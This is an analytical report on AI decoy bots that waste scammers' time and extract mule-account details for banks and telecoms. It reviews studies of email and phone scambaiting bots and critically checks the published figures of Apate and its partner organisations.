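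Disguising a voice convincingly is harder. One participant said scammers notice the static that some voice changers add, and have heard the same "old lady voice" from too many scambaiters. This participant preferred dedicated hardware to voice-changing software. Overused voices would be a problem for bots too. If every telephone company copied Daisy, scammers would soon learn to hang up on anyone who sounded like a confused grandmother.

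Some scambaiters put a lot of work into sound effects. When scammers send victims out to withdraw cash or buy gift cards, one participant plays car horns to sound as if they are driving. Another takes the scammer on an imaginary shopping trip, with engine noise, footsteps and the sounds of a shop, and also plays the shop assistant.

Technical-support scammers also expect to see the victim's computer. Almost all participants let them into an isolated system, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). Most add browsing history, photographs and documents to make it look used. One also connects a fake webcam that shows a notepad, because scammers become suspicious if a laptop has no camera. A bot limited to talking can only make excuses at this stage, so the broadband technician might give up on it long before he mentions money.

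Many of the methods used during the call are simple. Participants act confused, ask how to download the program, or claim that their bank is too small to have a website. When a scammer turns nasty, one participant stays in character and asks whether he would talk to his mother like that. About half sometimes end the call without revealing anything once they have the information they want. Others enjoy telling the scammer that he has wasted two hours.

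One participant put a typical successful call at two to three hours. Alsyefi and colleagues cite earlier research in which technical-support scammers took 17 minutes on average to reach the payment stage, so a bot that lasts five minutes will usually not get that far.

The scambaiters advised that automated systems should learn from real scam scripts, vary their voices and match the persona to the scam. Most considered wasted time one sign of success but also wanted the bots to collect details that somebody could act on. One dismissed Lenny because scammers "catch on very quickly", but few of the callers in the recordings said they had noticed. These are the opinions of volunteers remembering their own calls, and nobody measured which of their techniques worked.

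### Testing bots on email scammers

Researchers could test such bots more easily by email, where nobody expects an instant reply. Chen, Wang and Edwards (2023), in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, built a mail server that collected scam emails from public reporting sites and answered them under invented names. Between 12 July and 20 August 2022, it wrote to 877 addresses, divided equally between three methods. The first identified the kind of scam and sent a suitable reply that a person had written in advance. The second used GPT-Neo, a small language model, further trained on 658 conversations between scammers and human scambaiters. The third used the same model but trained it on business emails from the energy company Enron before training it on those conversations.

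The server got replies from 130 scammers, or 15%. The researchers excluded conversations with more than two identical replies, because the repetition suggested an automatic responder. They counted 54 valid conversations, although the figures for the three methods add up to 53. The prewritten replies started the most conversations, 20, and received an average of 2.45 messages in each. The model with the Enron training averaged four messages, and the one without it averaged just over two.

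Nearly all of the Enron model's lead came from two conversations, of 23 and 15 rounds. If each round contained one message from the scammer, the model's other 15 conversations averaged two scammer messages each, about the same as the other model's. The 23-round conversation began with an offer of money left in a bank account. The bot couldn't supply the private information the scammer wanted, but it mentioned that it was travelling to London, so he asked for a copy of the air ticket instead. He stopped writing after the bot sent a sentence that made no sense.

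In February and March 2023, the team ran two copies of the server against the same 374 reachable addresses for 12 days. Of the 92 scammers who answered at least one copy, 27 talked to both. This suggests that a scammer can talk to more than one bot and either not notice or not care.

In *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, Bajaj and Edwards (2023) repeated the experiment with a much better language model. From 9 April to 7 May 2023, they wrote to 819 scammers' addresses, again using three methods. One ChatGPT bot had instructions to be dull and gullible, keep the conversation going and ask follow-up questions. Another had very brief instructions and extracts from three conversations by human scambaiters. The third method, used for comparison, was the prewritten replies from 2022. After the researchers removed likely automatic responders, 254 conversations remained.

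| Method | Conversations | Average replies from scammer | Median replies | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with instructions | 93 | 5.38 | 3 | 2.8 days |
| ChatGPT with examples | 88 | 3.56 | 2 | 1.4 days |
| Prewritten replies | 73 | 3.78 | 2 | 1.3 days |

The longest conversation lasted 27.5 days, almost the whole experiment. Conversation length is measured from the scammer's first reply to the last, so it includes time spent on other things between replies.

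Surprisingly, the bot given a few lines of instructions did better than the one given examples from experienced people. This may be less because of the examples than because only the first bot was told to ask follow-up questions, which give the scammer something to answer.

The 2023 results are also hard to compare with those of 2022. The same prewritten replies started conversations with about 7% of addresses in 2022 and 27% in 2023. Bajaj and Edwards suggest the season as one possible cause. Comparisons within the 2023 experiment are much more reliable because scammers were assigned to methods at random, and there ChatGPT with instructions clearly did best.

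The bots still made mistakes. Each bot saw only the latest email, so it kept asking questions the scammer had already answered. This annoyed scammers but often kept them writing. One became suspicious and asked the bot to resend its first email, which it couldn't do. The bots sometimes accused the scammer of fraud, despite instructions not to, or said they were AI language models. One scammer insisted that no such thing existed and told the supposed victim to stop joking and send the information.

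### Game of Phones

The email experiments compared whole bots, so they couldn't show which tactics kept a scammer talking. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), again including Kaafar, tried to find out by treating a scam call as a game between two players. The scammer wants the name, number, expiry date and security code on a payment card. The bot tries to use up his time, and may give him invented details to keep him interested.

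On each turn, the scammer and the bot each choose from their own list of ten tactics. The scammer can create urgency, claim authority, work on the victim's emotions, promise a reward, ask for apparently harmless information, use technical jargon, reassure, build rapport, persist or hang up. The table lists the bot's tactics, with invented replies to the broadband technician as examples, and the share of turns on which each of three language models used each tactic.

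| Bot's tactic | Possible reply to the technician | GPT-4 | Mixtral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | "Let me just turn the oven off." | 34% | 27% | 1.1% |
| Obfuscation | "It's the blue one. Or was that the old one?" | 5.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Technical difficulty | "The screen has gone black." | 11% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Counter-questioning | "Why would errors on the line affect my computer?" | 4.3% | 9.2% | 70% |
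| Information fabrication | "The card number starts with 4929." | 14% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Malicious compliance | "You said close the window, so I've shut it. It's stuffy now." | 0.9% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Diversion | "My grandson works with computers, you know." | 2.7% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Pretended naivety | "Is the internet the same as the email?" | 25% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Verification request | "What's your employee number?" | 2.8% | 8.6% | 22% |
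| Reverse engineering | "Which office are you in, and what's your direct number?" | 0.1% | 7.1% | 0.1% |

The researchers ran 100 games of up to 50 turns with each model, with the same model playing both sides. For each player, a first request to the model produced a probability for every tactic, and the software drew a tactic at random. A second request turned that tactic into something to say. Another request checked the bot's reply for card details and other personal information so the software could work out the score. Both players could see the tactics and scores from the 20 most recent games, so they could learn without retraining.

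The scammer's score on a turn, which the researchers call his utility, has four parts:

score = card value + 5 × other information − 5 × (turn ÷ 50) + ending

The card value is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the card details the scammer has obtained. It is 1 when he has nothing, 2 when he has half and 4 when he has three-quarters, and the researchers cap it at 100 when he has everything. An incomplete card is almost worthless to a thief, so the value stays low until he has nearly all the details. Other information, such as an address, is worth 1 − e^(−0.15*r*), where *r* is the number of items, so each new item adds less than the one before. The third part subtracts a penalty for the time he spends. The ending adds 100 if he completes the card, 15 if he hangs up before the last turn, and otherwise nothing.

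Halfway through a game, a scammer with half of the card details and four other items scores 2 + 2.26 − 2.5, or about 1.8. With three-quarters of the card, he scores about 3.8. Completing the card is worth at least 100, so he has a strong reason to continue if he thinks he is close, but hanging up is attractive if he doesn't. The bot's score is always the negative of the scammer's.

Basta and colleagues then looked for the best mix of tactics for the bot. They made a grid of the scammer's tactics against the bot's and filled in the scammer's average score for each pair. From this they calculated a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time, because an opponent can take advantage of any other mix. The bot's equilibrium mix keeps the scammer's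 average score as low as possible, assuming he responds as well as he can.

| Model | Games won by scammer | Games with full card details | Average turns | Delay in bot's best mix | Questioning in bot's best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 11% | 35 | 12% | 6% |
| Mixtral | 88% | 24% | 29 | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | 41% | 13% | 42 | 13% | 72% |

The simulated scammer won 178 of the 300 games (59.3%), but he got the full card details in only 48, and those details were invented. Most of his other wins must have come from hanging up early. The paper's figure for hanging up, less than 0.1% of turns, must be wrong. It would mean that only a handful of games ended that way, and Mixtral's games would then have averaged more than 36 turns instead of 29.

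The best mix of tactics for each of the three models includes delay. Questioning is the main tactic in DeepSeek's mix and a smaller part of Mixtral's, but GPT-4's contains very little of it and uses fabricated information in 54% of turns. Basta and colleagues call both delay and questioning universally effective, but the results support this more strongly for delay. Both tactics probably work because they let the bot reply without giving away a card detail, while leaving the scammer some hope of getting one. A question also makes the scammer do the next bit of talking.

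One of the simulated calls shows how a bot loses. The scammer opens by building rapport, and the bot makes a verification request, asking which account he means. On turn 5 he says the matter is urgent, and the bot delays by saying that it is driving and wants to pull over. By turn 20 he has got the card number by persisting. The bot now gives him the expiry date too, but feigns naivety by asking why he needs the code. On turn 23 he returns to urgency, and the bot claims a technical difficulty, saying its phone is at 1%. He persists, and on turn 24 the bot says it thinks the code is 2-8-3, which ends the game. The scammer's score rises by only about 24 points on that turn, although the formula gives at least 100 for a complete card, so the published scores don't entirely follow the published rules.

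The bot lost many games by giving out card details too quickly between turns 13 and 25. Reassurance was the scammer's most common tactic and usually came before the first disclosure. The new bots still protected card details better than an earlier Macquarie system with fixed instructions. With DeepSeek, the average game length rose from about 23 turns to 42, and the share of games in which the scammer obtained the full card details fell from 49% to 13%. With GPT-4, games did not get longer, but that share fell from 38% to 11%.

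The comparison between models is less reliable. Each model played against itself, so DeepSeek may have done well as a bot partly because it was a poor scammer. Basta and colleagues also conclude that bots closer to their equilibrium did better, but in their own measurements Mixtral was closer than GPT-4 and lost far more often. The equilibrium is also based on little data in places, because DeepSeek used some tactics on only a few turns in 100 games.

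No simulation of this kind can show how long a real scammer would stay on the call. The simulated scammer had no other victims waiting, knew that the call would end by turn 50 and never tested the card. The model also leaves out real scammers' doubts about whether they are talking to a bot. The players exchanged text, so the results don't cover accents, background noise or awkward silences.

Silences could be a serious obstacle to using the system on the phone. A working version would need three requests to a language model on every turn, which Basta and colleagues estimate would take 1.5 to 6 seconds and cost 10 to 30 cents a conversation. They consider the wait acceptable, citing Wood and colleagues for the claim that scammers tolerate pauses of three to five seconds, but the main text of that study contains no such figure. The estimated delay is five to twenty times Kaafar's limit of 300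 milliseconds. A phone bot could get closer to that limit by choosing its next tactic while the scammer is still talking, or by keeping the same tactic for several turns.

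## Getting account details from scammers and passing them to banks

In *Game of Phones*, the bot tried to stop a scammer from completing a set of card details. A bank also wants the bot to get usable details from the scammer. His first name and the town he claims to be calling from are usually false. Different organisations can act on different kinds of scam intelligence.

| Detail | Who can act on it | What they can do |
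|---|---|---|
| Mule account | The bank that holds it, and banks whose customers might pay into it | Freeze the account, or warn customers and stop their payments |
| Crypto wallet | Cryptocurrency exchanges | Refuse to send customers' money there, and trace earlier payments on the public ledger |
| Telephone number | Telephone companies | Block or divert calls from it |
| Web address | Hosting companies, browsers and internet providers | Remove the page or block access |
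| Imitated brand and script | The organisation that scammers are imitating | Warn its customers |

The mule account is usually the most useful detail for a bank, because it is where the victim's money arrives first. It can also be hard to find by watching transactions. According to Recorded Future's *Money Mule Intelligence*, criminals use these accounts for ordinary-looking spending so that the accounts attract little attention until the stolen money has gone. Recorded Future sells lists of mule accounts, so it has an interest in making them sound hard to find, but this is an obvious tactic for criminals to use.

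The money is much harder to follow after it leaves the first account. The identity-checking company Sumsub (2026) describes an Indian victim of a fake trading platform whose money went through four layers of mule accounts, with 76 accounts in the first layer, 493 in the second, 12,720 in the third and 7,218 in the fourth. The scammers only needed to tell him about accounts in the first layer. A bank that knew about one of those 76 accounts could have stopped a payment to it. Investigators who started afterwards had more than 20,000 accounts to sort through.

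A scammer has to name an account to receive a bank transfer, but he has good reasons to wait until late in the conversation. The victim won't pay until he or she is frightened or hopeful enough, and anyone who hears the account number might report it. If a bank then freezes the account, the scammer has to find another and may lose the money in it.

### When to ask

The bot has to decide when to bring up payment. If a scammer posing as a broadband technician has only just mentioned errors on the line, a bot that asks for his bank account number will sound like a scambaiter. If the bot waits for him to mention payment, he may hang up first because he is bored, suspicious or finishing his shift.

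Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tenth of the remaining scammers give up after each message. If the bot asks for account details after two messages, 81% are still there, but if only a fifth of them will answer, it succeeds with 16% of the scammers it started with. After eight messages, 43% remain, and if three-fifths of them will answer, it succeeds with 26%. After 16 messages, four-fifths might answer, but only 19% remain, so the success rate falls to 15%. In this example, the bot gets details from more scammers by asking after eight messages than after two or 16.

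The right moment to ask for account details also depends on the scam. An advance-fee email mentions money from the start, so a victim might naturally ask in the first reply where to send it. Pig-butchering scammers take much longer to bring up money, as CHATTERBOX's conversations showed.

A bot can make its request for an account number less suspicious by sounding eager to pay. It might say, "I've got the transfer page open, what do I put in the box?", which is what the scammer has been hoping to hear. If he avoids the question, the bot can act confused again and ask later. Once he has given one account, the bot can say the bank rejected the payment and ask if he has another.

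### "Send to which account?"

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) measured how often real scammers disclose account details by email. An unnamed company had run a scambaiting system for 154 days and gave the researchers its message database under a confidentiality agreement. The company had collected scammers' email addresses from spam honeypots and other scambaiting platforms. Its system wrote to 2,638 addresses under ten invented identities, and the two sides exchanged 18,797 messages.

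The system gave ChatGPT the conversation so far with an instruction to act as a scambaiter, then showed the suggested reply to a human operator. The operator had to approve every message, even in the 120-day phase that the researchers call "LLM-only", when operators sent the suggestions unchanged. For another 34 days, operators could edit the suggestions before sending them. The company also kept changing its prompts and tactics, so editing wasn't the only difference between the two phases.

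Of the opening messages, 1,285 (48.7%) received a reply. About half of the unanswered messages went to addresses that had already stopped working, so the bot was more convincing than this rate suggests. Openings that got no reply averaged 551 characters, compared with 226 for those that got one. A long, careful email may look odd from someone who is supposed to be gullible. But the company didn't vary the length at random, so something else about the longer messages or their recipients could explain the difference.

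Scammers disclosed mule accounts in 466 conversations, or 17.7% of those the bot tried to start. The share is roughly 23% without the dead addresses. The rate of about 32% in the paper's abstract is based only on conversations in which the scammer replied at least once.

Even with this definition, the figures don't match, because 466 is 36% of 1,285, not 31.7%. To get 31.7%, the researchers must have divided by 1,468, the number left after subtracting the 1,170 addresses counted as silent elsewhere in the paper. The paper doesn't explain why it has two counts of answered conversations. The table gives the disclosure rate under each count, using some numbers calculated from the published percentages.

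| Share of | Unedited replies | Replies open to editing | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opening messages | 17.8% (332 of 1,865) | 17.3% (134 of 773) | 17.7% (466 of 2,638) |
| Answered conversations, higher count | 30.9% (332 of 1,074) | 34.0% (134 of 394) | 31.7% (466 of 1,468) |
| Answered conversations, lower count | 37.3% (332 of 891) | 34.0% (134 of 394) | 36.3% (466 of 1,285) |

Siadati and colleagues conclude that human editing made scammers slightly more likely to disclose an account, raising the rate from 30.9% to 34.0% of answered conversations. But the two counts of answered conversations differ only for the phase without editing, and with the lower count the unedited bot did better. As a share of all opening messages, disclosures were almost equally common with and without editing. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that editing led more scammers to reveal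 an account.

Disclosures did come sooner in the editing phase, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, and 9.1 turns instead of 10.8. The median differed much less, at 3.2 days with editing and 3.3 days for the whole deployment, so most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority of slow conversations. The editing phase may have included fewer of these because it lasted only 34 days.

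It is also unclear how much the operators edited the suggestions. The researchers report that operators accepted 69% of 2,760 suggestions unedited, but their breakdown by size of edit shows changes to 58%, which would leave only 42% untouched. Either way, the company needed a lot of human work. Over both phases, operators approved about 20 outgoing messages for every conversation that produced an account.

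The timing suggests that a bot can ask for account details quite early, at least by email. Half of the disclosures came within eight turns, and 13% within the first three. The bot's most repeated phrases included "let me know where to send the money" and "could you please provide the bank account details". Many scammers evidently don't mind such a direct question from someone who is offering to pay.

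Scammers who eventually disclosed an account also tended to answer faster, with a median delay of 2.4 hours compared with 6.9 hours for the others. An operator with limited time could therefore focus on those who reply quickly. Only about 5% of conversations resumed after a gap of more than 28 days, so the researchers suggest closing a conversation after 28 days of silence.

Successful conversations averaged 23 messages, compared with seven for unsuccessful ones. Siadati and colleagues take this as evidence that persistence works. But scammers disclosed their account details after about ten turns on average. The disclosure itself probably explains some of the extra length, because a scammer who has just sent his account number has good reason to keep writing until the money arrives.

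The figures are best treated as approximate, because the paper elsewhere gives the number of successful conversations as 509 and as 33. The company passed the details to law enforcement and to financial firms, including through FS-ISAC, an organisation through which such firms share warnings. Siadati and colleagues don't report how many different accounts the 466 conversations revealed, how many were new to the banks or how many the banks froze.

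Bots may get more disclosures if a separate program keeps track of the stage of the conversation and guides the language model's next reply. Puppeteer, a system by Charnsethikul and colleagues, works this way. In controlled tests using a fake Amazon refund scam, it obtained a shipping address 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a language model working alone. However, a scammer may guard a shipping address less carefully than a bank account.

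### Apate's 250,000 items

Apate says it has collected more than 250,000 pieces of scam intelligence, including web addresses, bank details and mule accounts, according to SecurityLab's *Цифровой лохотрон наоборот* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Wired article. That is about one item for every ten of its 2.5 million conversations, but Apate has not given a disclosure rate.

This doesn't mean that Apate's bots do worse than the email system, because the two count different things. Siadati and colleagues count a conversation once if it produces an account, however many accounts the scammer names. Apate counts items, and a single call could produce a telephone number, a web address and two accounts. If that happened in one call out of ten and the other nine callers hung up, Apate could count four items in ten conversations, although only one scammer had disclosed an account.

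Apate's total also includes web addresses, which a bot can collect from a phishing message without persuading anyone to reveal them. But its conversations include many short calls that probably ended before the caller mentioned payment. The email study's 32% excludes scammers who never replied. Email scammers can also take a day to decide whether to trust the victim, and they send the account number in writing, which makes it easy for software to find.

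It is also unclear whether Apate counts the same item again when another scammer mentions it. GSMA reports that TPG's pilot identified more than 20,000 impersonated organisations in about 280,000 calls. Scammers mostly imitate well-known banks, telephone companies and government agencies, and there aren't 20,000 of those in Australia, so the figure probably counts each time a scammer used an organisation's name. If Apate counts the 250,000 items in the same way, one mule account could appear many times. A bank only needs to freeze that account once, though repeated mentions can still help the bank because they suggest that scammers are still using it.

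In July 2026 Apate also discovered a market in verified Indian bank accounts. These have passed a bank's identity checks, so a buyer can use them without showing his own papers. VPNCentral's *Telegram channels are turning verified bank and fintech accounts into money mule marketplaces* reports that sellers in such markets offer accounts with documents, help with setup, and a replacement if a bank freezes one.

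A seller may have many accounts that no scammer has used yet, so finding the market could be more useful to banks than finding a single account in a call. But India's Central Bureau of Investigation confirmed 850,000 mule accounts in 2025, opened through 700 bank branches, according to Frank on Fraud's *India Has A Money Mule Problem*. Apate's discovery would have to lead to a very large number of accounts to make much difference to that total.

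### One account number, from the call to the bank

Neither Apate nor Commonwealth Bank publishes its procedure step by step, but an invented case can show what has to happen. Suppose the broadband technician claims to have found hackers on the customer's computer and wants A$900 to remove them. The bot agrees to pay and asks where to send the money. The technician reads out a six-digit code that identifies the bank and branch, then an account number.

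The bot first has to get the account number right. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike on a bad line, and one wrong digit makes the number useless or identifies somebody else's account. The bot can read the number back, as a careful customer would, or deliberately get a digit wrong so that the scammer corrects it. Software then extracts the account number from the transcript and stores it with the time, the recording, the phone number the scammer used and the company he claimed to work for.

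Software can then check immediately whether the code belongs to a real bank and whether the account number has a plausible length. It can also search earlier conversations for the same account. The bank that holds the account can learn much more, such as when the customer opened it, who has been paying into it and whether the money leaves within minutes. Other banks can't see most of this, so they have to rely more on the bot's conversation.

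If the account looks suspicious enough, Apate sends an alert to its clients' computer systems. CommBank says this information reaches its scam controls in near real time. If one of the bank's customers later tries to send money to that account, the bank can show them a warning, hold the payment while somebody calls them, or refuse to make it.

CommBank (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank's systems already process more than 20 million payments a day and send customers about 40,000 warnings, or roughly one for every 500 payments. The account details Apate collects add to the evidence a bank has from its customers' usual payments and earlier victims' reports.

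Blocking the payment protects only Commonwealth Bank's customers. If the mule account is at another bank, that bank has to freeze it to protect everyone else. Commonwealth Bank can pass on the details, but the other bank has to investigate the account and decide what to do.

### How account details go wrong

Some account numbers will be out of date, since a mule account may already have been emptied or reported by another victim. Email conversations take days to produce an account number, but most of that time does no harm because a scammer normally names an account he expects to use right away. The delay that matters is between the scammer giving the number and the bank receiving it.

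Even a prompt freeze may not disrupt a large gang for long. The Week's *The mule network* (2026) reports that gangs in India recruit thousands of account holders a month, including students, migrant workers and unemployed people, often paying them a few thousand rupees. Losing a few hundred accounts a month does these gangs little harm. A freeze can still protect the next person about to pay into that account, which is probably a more realistic aim than putting the gang out of business.

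Other account numbers will be false. A scammer may invent one to check whether the victim really tries to pay. The bot doesn't, and it gives itself away if it says the transfer worked. A made-up number is fairly harmless if the account doesn't exist, because the bank finds nothing to freeze. A misheard number that matches a real customer's account is more dangerous.

A scammer who realises he is talking to a bot can also plant someone else's account number, such as a rival gang's or that of an innocent person he wants to harm. Hearing the same account number in several conversations is useful evidence, but doesn't rule this out, because one gang could give the same number to fifty bots.

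The bank therefore needs evidence from the account itself before freezing it, especially because the holder may be innocent. Moneylife Foundation's *Fraud Alert* describes people in India who lost access to their money for months. A mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken freeze, because it delays one payment and the customer can usually ignore it. A bank could reasonably show a warning after a single report but wait for stronger evidence before freezing an account. Apate's published totals don't include how many of its 250,000 items turned out to be wrong.

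### What the banks and TPG do with the information

When Macquarie University announced the Commonwealth Bank pilot, it said the aim was to share "actionable scam intelligence" with the bank. CommBank says it now uses the information to issue alerts and blocks, spot new kinds of scam, improve its detection systems and help coordinate action with other companies. It gives no examples, and Roberts, who runs the bank's fraud group, said that "we don't share specific methods".

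This secrecy is reasonable because scammers can read press releases. But the bank could publish how many payments it stopped because of Apate without revealing how. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much Apate contributed to the 76% fall in customers' scam losses.

TPG is a telephone company and can't stop bank payments. GSMA reports that it instead uses the conversations to refine its rules for identifying scam calls. The bots' recordings show which organisations scammers imitate, what scripts they follow and when they are busiest. If many callers start pretending to be from the same bank, TPG can look for similarities in their numbers and calling patterns.

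TPG diverts only calls that its filter has already flagged as suspicious, so these calls contain little about the scams that the filter misses. A filter trained mainly on calls it flagged itself could become very good at recognising familiar scams while new ones still reach customers. Calls to honeypot numbers would help, because they reach a bot whether or not the filter has flagged them.

The most striking result is still that the unnamed Australian bank reportedly thwarted 22 scam operations. *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报* (杨, 2026), another retelling of the TechCrunch story, calls them 项目, which can mean projects or schemes, so they may not be 22 separate gangs. An operation could be anything from a single fake investment website to a call centre with hundreds of staff.

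"Thwart" is just as vague. The bank might have had websites taken down, frozen groups of related accounts or helped the police make arrests. Scammers can replace a website in a day, but arrests could stop them for years. The bank reportedly used outbound bots, which fits best with online investment scams, where a bot can join a group and ask how to invest. Without the bank's name, any dates or an estimate of the money involved, the 22 operations are only weak evidence that the method works.

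BeeSafe, a competitor of Apate, also sends undercover AI agents to talk to attackers by text, voice, email and social media, according to *BeeSafe AI*, a page from the American start-up investor Y Combinator. It also aims to uncover the infrastructure behind scams and turn the conversations into information that customers can use.

### Why banks are willing to pay

Banks have more reason to buy account details when they bear some of the cost of scams, as they have in Britain since mandatory reimbursement began in October 2024. Under the rules as introduced, the firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it normally split the cost equally. A British bank with a list of mule accounts can therefore save money by stopping its customers from paying into those accounts, and by closing any that it holds itself before more stolen money arrives.

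Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament approved in February 2025, takes a different approach from Britain's. According to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's analysis, *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, a victim may be able to get money back from a company that didn't have the required controls. In Britain, a victim doesn't normally have to show that the bank did anything wrong.

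The framework is starting in stages. The dates come from the Australian Treasury (2026), Martin's *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (2026), and *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC. AFCA, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, is a free service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

| Date | Change |
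|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | AFCA gains the power to examine receiving banks and mule accounts in scam complaints |
| 28 May 2026 | The government designates banks, telephone companies and key digital platforms as the first sectors |
| 1 September 2026 | Deadline for these companies to join AFCA |
| 31 March 2027 | Most duties begin, and AFCA starts hearing scam complaints under the framework |
| End of 2027 | The government expects the remaining duties to have begun |

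The later dates could still change. ANAO, the national audit office, found that by March 2026 the Treasury had identified 15 major and 16 minor delays in its preparations. In late October, ASIC was still consulting on how it would oversee AFCA's new role, and AFCA hadn't finalised its rules for scam cases.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, banks can face penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages. Under the draft rules, verified losses below A$3,000 would also be reimbursed automatically, without a full investigation. Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* argues that many Australian victims still bear losses that victims elsewhere can recover.

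Australian banks already face some of this pressure. Martin reports that AFCA received 6,706 scam-related complaints in the year to June 2026, up 12%. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that ASIC has secured a A$35 million penalty from a retail bank for scam-prevention failures, before most of the new duties have begun.

Apate's service helps a bank in this position show that it was actively looking for scams, even when the service doesn't stop a particular payment. But it also makes inaction harder to defend. If Apate reports a mule account on Monday and the bank lets a customer pay into it on Thursday without a warning, the customer could use the alert as evidence in a complaint.

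## What the figure of 17 years measures

Apate appears to count 24 hours of conversation as one day. The TPG pilot's "more than 100 days" was just over 155,000 minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers*, an article on the Australian number-lookup site Reverseau, which is about 108 days of 24 hours. On the same basis, 17 years is about 149,000 hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes for each of the 2.5 million conversations.

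Seventeen years of talking to bots around the clock equals about 75 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Apate's bots have worked for customers for roughly two years, so they took up the equivalent of about 37 full-time callers' working hours over that period. Callers also spend part of each shift waiting for someone to answer. If they talk for only half the shift, the bots took up all the talking time of about 75 callers.

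A single call centre would notice that loss, but it is small across the industry. The United States Institute of Peace estimates that 500,000 people work as scammers worldwide, according to *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, Reverseau's retelling of an Australian Financial Review report. Divided among them, 149,000 hours is 18 minutes each over the two years. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that gangs might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Divided among those 220,000, it is 41 minutes each. Both comparisons are rough, because many of these people never contact an Australian and many telephone scammers work in ordinary offices elsewhere.

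The number of calls diverted to the bots is small too. Australian telephone companies reported blocking more than 2.8 billion scam calls between December 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 1.5 million a day, according to the communications regulator ACMA (2026). At that rate, they block as many calls in ten hours as TPG has diverted to the bots in a year and a half.

### Many short calls and a few long ones

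TPG's calls are much shorter than Apate's overall average. The pilot's 280,000 calls averaged 31 seconds each based on the rounded total of 100 days, or 33 seconds based on the total of 155,000 minutes. Niesche (2025) reported 435,000 calls totalling seven months in *Artificial intelligence a smart weapon to scam the scammers*, published in The Australian. A later count was 600,000 calls totalling more than 500 days.

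| TPG count | Calls | Scammers' time | Average for all calls | Average for calls since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 280,000 | 108 days | 33 seconds | |
| December 2025 | 435,000 | 7 months | 42 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Later count | 600,000 | 500 days | 72 seconds | 150 seconds |

The most recent calls lasted, on average, more than four times as long as those in the pilot. Better bots could explain this, but TPG was also diverting fewer calls each month. If it had stopped sending the bots calls that were likely to end immediately, the average would have risen without any improvement in the conversations. Apate could also have changed which calls it counts.

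An average of half a minute doesn't mean that a typical scammer talked for half a minute. Here is an invented set of 1,000 calls with about the same average as the pilot:

| Calls | Length of each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5 seconds | 67 minutes |
| 150 | 1 minute | 150 minutes |
| 45 | 5 minutes | 225 minutes |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |

The average call lasts 32.5 seconds, but four calls in five end after five seconds, and the longest 50 calls account for 60% of the total time. Without the 800 shortest calls, the average is 2.4 minutes.

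Something similar probably explains a contradiction in the pilot's figures. *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers* gives an average interaction of 2.6 minutes, but 280,000 calls of that length would take 728,000 minutes, nearly five times the reported total. The figures fit if the average covers only about 60,000 of the calls, or 21%. The other 220,000 would then have ended almost immediately, or at least before anything Apate counted as an interaction.

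The total also limits how many calls can have been long. Technical-support scammers take an average of 17 minutes to reach the payment stage. Even if calls of that length had taken up all of the pilot's call time, there could have been only about 9,100 of them, or 3.3% of the calls diverted. Kaafar told Marketplace that conversations very often last 20 to 27 minutes. By the same reasoning, at most 18% of Apate's 2.5 million conversations can have reached 20 minutes, and the true share must be lower because shorter conversations took up some of the time.

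The longest calls show that a bot can occasionally fool a scammer for a very long time, but they have almost no effect on these averages. GSMA's 54-minute call made up about 0.03% of the pilot's time, and the calls of more than two hours that SecurityLab reports would matter even less in a total of 149,000 hours. The call that Niesche describes, about the invented MacBook purchase, lasted seven and a half minutes, which was still over ten times TPG's average at the time.

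The 54-minute call may not have come from TPG. *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers* puts the pilot's longest call at 31 minutes, while Kaafar told Australia's Economic Accelerator that 54 minutes was the longest conversation "as part of deployment", without naming a customer. GSMA may have included a call from elsewhere.

TPG's averages are also well below the five minutes that VPNOverview reported for the university's early bots. The difference doesn't necessarily mean the bots have got worse, since the early tests used honeypot numbers and the researchers may not have counted calls that ended immediately.

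### Where most of the 17 years came from

TPG supplied nearly a quarter of the conversations but only 500 days of the 17 years, or about 8%. The remaining 1.9 million conversations must have averaged 4.3 minutes. TPG's calls are the best documented part of Apate's work, so over nine-tenths of the 17 years comes from conversations that are less well documented.

Most of that time must also be recent. In June 2025 the Australian Department of Education quoted Kaafar as saying that the bots' conversations took up a total of 600 hours of scammers' time a month, which is close to the TPG pilot's figure of about 650. At 600 hours a month, Apate would have needed more than 20 years to reach 149,000 hours. To get there by October 2026, it had to average about 9,000 hours a month from June 2025, roughly 15 times the earlier rate. TPG's calls still supplied only 600 or 700 of those monthly hours.

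Commonwealth Bank accounts for some of the growth. Its Apate bots, which use mobile numbers supplied by TPG, held more than 272,000 conversations after they launched in August 2025, according to *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*. At an average of 4.3 minutes each, those conversations would total less than 20,000 hours. Even with TPG's calls included, nearly 80% of the 17 years remains unexplained.

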